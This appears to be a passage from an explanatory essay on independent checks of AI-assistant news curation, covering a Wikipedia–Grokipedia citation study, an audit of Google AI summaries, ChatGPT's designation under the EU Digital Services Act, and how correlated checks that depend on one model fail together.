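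The resident could go straight to the newspaper's website. Ofcom's *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* (2026) reports that 57% of UK adults get news directly from publishers' sites and apps. She would avoid her assistant but might still read text written by AI, since Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of American news articles. For a council looking for an independent check, who went to the other town to gather the information matters more than whether AI wrote the article.

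### Two encyclopedias

People who don't want to read many articles on a subject have long used encyclopedias. Volunteers write Wikipedia and keep a public history of every change, so a reader can find out what somebody deleted and why. In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its Grok models. Readers can suggest corrections, but the AI decides what to publish.

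*Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) compares the sources that the two encyclopedias cite. The October 2026 revision of the study, first released in December 2025, covers nearly 600,000 citations in 1,000 pairs of articles on the same topics. These were the topics that Wikipedia's editors had revised most often, so the results may not hold for obscure ones.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
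|---|---|---|
| Citations per 1,000 words | 34.0 | 21.8 |
| Share of citations to journalism | 43.5% | 30.9% |
| Share of citations to academic work | About 27% | About 10% |
| Academic share in a typical history or society article | 36% | 14% |

Grokipedia partly replaced these with charities and think tanks, whose share was 2.7 times Wikipedia's, and posts by private individuals, whose share was 4.9 times Wikipedia's. Mehdizadeh and colleagues stress that these categories describe types of source, not quality. A think tank's report on refugee housing could be better than a newspaper's. Many pairs of articles also had quite similar mixes of sources. But someone who reads about the same event in both encyclopedias will often get accounts that rely on different institutions, and she can't tell this from the text alone.

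Grokipedia and Wikipedia aren't independent either. Mehdizadeh and colleagues cite earlier research in which about a third of Grokipedia's entries closely resembled Wikipedia's. AI developers also train models on Wikipedia, so an assistant that agrees with it may only be repeating it. The resident gains more from Wikipedia's edit histories and links to sources she can open than from using it as a second opinion.

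### Looking at what users are shown

Researchers can study assistants from outside by asking them questions. WashU (2026) describes an audit by researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, who ran 55,393 Google searches on trending topics in March and April 2026. AI summaries appeared for 13.7% of searches overall, but for nearly 65% of those worded as questions and only 7.5% of political ones. On average, the summaries cited more credible sites than the first page of results did. However, about 11% of the checkable claims contradicted the cited pages or weren't supported by them. Almost 30% of the cited sites weren't on the first page of results, so Google seems to choose sources for its summaries through a separate, undisclosed process.

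This comes closer than most research to examining selection, and Full Fact also scores whether answers on democratic questions are balanced. But in all these tests, the researchers see only the answers to their own questions, so they can't tell what an assistant has shown one resident over a month, after it has adapted to her.

European law may give them a way to find out. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, puts extra duties on the largest services. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, which makes it subject to these duties. Bruns (2026) points out in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* that the law has no category for AI assistants. ChatGPT's search function has about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, far above the threshold of 45 million. OpenAI must meet the duties by January 2027. They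 include a yearly outside audit, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) will let vetted researchers request internal data to study systemic risks, which include harm to elections, public debate and media pluralism. Other researchers get access only to data that is already public on ChatGPT's interface. Since people's conversations with an assistant are private, this public data probably won't reveal much about how the assistant selects information.

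It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the law covers. The designation is based on its search function, but many answers don't involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess, but the Commission hasn't settled this. If the chat function doesn't count, researchers might be able to study the articles ChatGPT found for the resident but not the answers it gave her without searching.

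AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes the most relevant request so far, in which the group sought data on how Google's AI summaries affect visits to other websites. The data could settle part of the argument over publishers' income. A similar request could cover which sources an assistant cited in answers to European users about refugee housing last year, and how often, without identifying anyone.

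AI companies have also volunteered to admit outsiders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay about the pace of AI development, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded outside evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this. Given the essay's subject, these evaluators will presumably look for dangerous capabilities and unsafe behaviour, and they would have no particular reason to check which articles an assistant shows to someone reading about refugees.

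Evaluators embedded in AI companies could do a lot to inform people's beliefs about the dangers of AI, since no survey or reporter could have discovered the Medicare breach while only OpenAI knew about it. That depends on whether the evaluators may publish their findings without the company's permission. Full Fact agrees with the head of Microsoft AI that auditors shouldn't be embedded in the companies. Their concern is reasonable, because a company can remove an evaluator who embarrasses it. But outside testers can't read the company's internal records. Evaluators whom a regulator appoints and pays could have both access and independence.

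### Who checks the checkers?

An advisory committee can be biased, a statistics office can make mistakes, and broadcasters and evaluators have their own interests. If the council had to verify each of them with a more reliable checker, it would have to verify that checker too, and could never finish.

Checks can be useful without being perfect, provided they fail in different ways. If the council has five checks, each with a 40% chance of missing a particular slant, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that all five miss it is about 1%. None of them has to be the final authority. For example, comparing reporters' accounts with official figures can expose errors in the figures or exaggeration in the accounts. When two checks disagree, the council knows what to investigate, even if it can't yet tell which is wrong.

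The calculation changes if all five checks rely on the same model, as it does for curators who all search with one assistant. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a slant comes from that model, in which case none of the checks can detect it. The chance that all five miss the slant rises to about 21%, and adding more checks of the same kind can't bring it below 20%. The council would gain more from replacing one of the five with a check that doesn't use the model.

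More checks also produce more false alarms. If each of the five has a 5% chance of reporting a slant that isn't there, the chance that at least one will do so is about 23%. The council should therefore respond to an alarm by investigating, not by throwing out the letters.

AI can still do some of the checking if people test its work. Mehdizadeh and colleagues needed to sort far more citations than they could read, so they had a main AI model classify all of them and a second model classify a sample of 400. Two people then classified 200 of those. Where the models agreed and the two people agreed with each other, the main model matched the people on 134 of 135 citations. Where the models disagreed, the people mostly disagreed too, and the main model matched them on only 3 of the 15 citations where the people agreed. The researchers therefore know roughly where the classification is weak.

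This works because a person can look at a citation and judge its category. But checking the articles an assistant found doesn't reveal the ones it missed. To find those, somebody has to build the sample without the assistant.

The council could do this for the barracks in a few days by drawing twenty towns at random from the government's list of every town that houses refugees and telephoning them. If 5% of such towns had serious trouble, the chance that no more than three of the twenty would report it is about 98%. If the rate were 40%, as the resident came to believe from her ten reports, that chance would be under 2%. Twenty calls couldn't distinguish 5% from 10%, but they would reveal an error as large as hers, as long as the people who answered had seen the site for themselves and didn't ask an assistant.
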